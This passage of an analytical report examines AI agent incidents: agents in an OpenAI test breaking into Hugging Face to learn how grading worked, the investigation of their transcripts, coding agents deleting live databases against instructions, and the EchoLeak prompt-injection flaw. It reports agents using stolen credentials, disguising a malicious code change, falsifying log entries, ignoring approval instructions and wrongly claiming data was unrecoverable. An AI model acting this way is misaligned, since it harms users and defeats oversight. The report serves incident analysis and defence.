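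Pausing the test would have been a safe failure, and the main downside would have been a delayed measurement. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter procedure that fails closed, meaning that doubt leads to a pause. Software reads the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If those staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

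OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. It would be more convincing if OpenAI reported how many false alarms the same monitoring raises in an ordinary week.

The agents could have failed safely too, by reporting that they could not solve their tasks. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test would have counted an honest report as a failure, so it gave the agents no reason to stop.

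### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that language models sorted its security alerts and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that might have to investigate an agent would benefit from choosing and testing such a model beforehand.

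The fuller reconstruction depended partly on luck. According to a summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over a machine at another cloud provider and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from that machine and matched them with its server logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of that sequence would have been lost if the agents had wiped the machine.

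Hugging Face could establish from this evidence how the agents got in and what they reached. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity tests. But on 16 July the company still did not know which model was behind the attack, or who was running it.

OpenAI did not know either, and when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so only as a customer asking about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and that OpenAI's server name and the same storage account appeared in its own investigation. The match was strong evidence because the two companies had collected their records separately.

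Neither company held the third set of evidence. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team reports that through its monitoring it found two public stores the agents had used, and retrieved 510 of the 544 files in them. The upload times span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The files are too few to reconstruct the attack, but they could be used to check the companies' accounts of that evening.

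### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents' goal was to steal the test solutions. OpenAI's report likewise describes them as looking for solutions. The invited investigators reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

They found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. The agents didn't submit them, because they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed without breaking into anything.

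Hugging Face's logs were compatible with either motive, since an agent looking for solutions and one looking for clues about grading might open the same files. The investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to tell the motives apart. Written reasons can omit the real cause of an action, as the hint experiments showed. But these messages also assigned work that other agents then carried out, which makes them better evidence than an explanation an agent writes afterwards.

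### Six days with the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

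To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random from the copy of the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that many transcripts had gaps. Overall, the collection covered a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

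A sample of 100 messages gives only a rough estimate. If the investigators had traced 91 of them, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 95 per cent. The check also covers only this board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, for instance by sharing files through outside services. The investigators think such traffic was a small part of the total.

An earlier message board was missing altogether. OpenAI told the investigators that switching to a fresh installation of Artifactory on 6 July had erased the board's messages. OpenAI's own report adds that the company preserved the old server's storage. If the messages survive in that storage, both statements can be true, and a later investigation could still read them. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

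The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. The reconstructed times were enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but might not be enough to show which of two agents acted first.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were all small-scale and obvious. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. These two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Until OpenAI explains the difference, readers cannot assume that either set is complete and accurate. A signature would not resolve this, because it would show only that nobody had changed an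 entry after signing.

### AI agents as investigators

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Even one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read, so one person working full time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

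These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. Wijk told The New York Times that the AI analysis's main fault was being "very credulous".

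Another concern is that the model used for the analysis had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by their analysts but are not confident they would have detected it. A second analysis by a model from another developer would reduce this risk. Investigators could also measure how much their analysts miss by inserting known events into copies of the transcripts and counting how many the analysts report.

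People checked selected passages by hand, and evidence other than the AI summaries supports the broad findings. For example, the number of messages comes from the board itself, and Hugging Face's logs confirm the break-in. The findings about how often agents had a certain motive, or how they viewed what they were doing, depend much more on the analysts' judgement. Wijk and colleagues accept that a careful person with enough time would have made fewer errors, but nobody could have read this much in six days.

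### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company had responded, and the agents' later compromise of its own infrastructure. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work.

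Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. His criticism carries some weight because his organisation supplied one of the investigators. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that outsiders inspect nuclear and aviation systems even though their makers also have trade secrets.

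The investigators reply that OpenAI staff answered their questions openly and twice invited them back to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Cotra said their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and they didn't understand how the agents organised themselves until the last day. This suggests that the extra visits were useful, but also that six days may have been too few.

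Their report states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it covers only the material they examined, so it cannot answer Shlegeris's objection about material they never saw.

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free credits. But the investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this helps readers judge the report, but the pressure will remain as long as companies can decide whether to be investigated.

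METR proposes that outside experts lead or review investigations into the most serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators could then run experiments to test what caused the behaviour, which they can't do with transcripts alone.

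In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its internal models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. For example, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security, and can choose which staff its assessors may interview.

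The terms improve on the July investigation in some ways. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how each removal weakens its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from an employee and OpenAI declines to confirm it formally, Apollo cannot publish the information but can disclose that OpenAI declined, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

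### A notification after 84 days

Hugging Face could compare its logs with OpenAI's because both sets still existed a week after the attack. Such a comparison may not be possible until much later. A portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, but the government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

These two dates do not show how much of the delay came before anyone detected the access and how much came after. Delay before detection would point to poor monitoring, while delay after it would point to a slow decision to notify. A dated internal record of when staff first saw the evidence would distinguish them, but the organisation that gave the notice would normally hold that record.

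A delay this long can also outlast the portal's access logs, and the portal's owner then has to rely on the other side's account. It would be safer to notify the owner as soon as there is credible evidence of access, even if the investigation is unfinished. The notice should include the times and accounts involved so the owner can save the matching logs.

### Deletions without an attacker

Three widely reported cases involved agents that deleted their users' data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out a coding agent from Replit, reported that it had deleted a live database after he told it to make no changes. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had begun deleting her email although she had told it to wait for her approval. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS,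 reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request to its hosting provider.

| Case | Evidence from outside the model | Explanation that needs more evidence | What would have been safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion | The agent "panicked" | No permission to change live data during the freeze |
| OpenClaw | The owner saw the deletions and had to stop the agent from her computer | A summary of the conversation had dropped her instruction | Deletion only after an approval that the harness checks |
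| PocketOS | The database and backups became unavailable | The agent thought that the request would affect only a test system | A credential limited to the test system, and backups stored elsewhere |

The deletions are much better documented than the reasons for them. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the explanations come from what the agents wrote when their users asked what had happened, which is weak evidence of a cause. Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he restored it. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

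Yue's explanation is easier to test, because a saved copy of the context from just before the first deletion would show whether her instruction was still in it.

An investigator can see that the agents had too much power without knowing the cause. All three had permission to make a destructive change, and the users had relied at least partly on written instructions to prevent it. A harness that refused the change would have given the same protection whether the model forgot, misread or ignored the instruction.

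### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and work documents. An outsider could email a user instructions planted for the assistant. If the assistant read that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send internal data out of the company without the user clicking on anything.

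The demonstration showed that data could leave this way. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. The claim about customers is harder for outsiders to verify, because it depends on records that Microsoft holds and on whether those records would show such a leak. A customer could check its own network logs, but some of the traffic might run only between Microsoft's servers.

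A safe failure here would have been an answer that left out the outside email, or one that the software blocked from contacting any outside address. Label checks like those described earlier could enforce either, as long as the software labelled the email as untrusted and checked every route by which data could leave.

### From one case to a rate

One well-documented case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. After the Hugging Face attack, nobody can safely assume that agents in separate test environments will stay isolated if they share a package server.

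The same case gives very little evidence of how often such things happen. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board, which would be 2.4 per cent if there were 50,000 agents. These were not independent events, because one agent's message made the board easier for others to find and agents recruited each other. During the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 active agents on the board joined in, but that figure covers only agents that had already found the board.

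The rate would also depend on the setting. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. In its preliminary tests, giving the agents the instructions and harness from its coding product cut attempts to compromise outside systems by more than 99 per cent. These are the company's own results, but they are a good reason not to apply the July figures to an agent that answers delivery questions.

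Collecting more cases helps show how varied the failures are. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and invented results. As with the bug reports from GitHub, a failure rate cannot be calculated from these incidents.

Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The New York Times that he could not be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants to make reporting compulsory. That would improve the count of incidents, but calculating their rate would also require companies to report how many times their agents ran under similar conditions without an incident.
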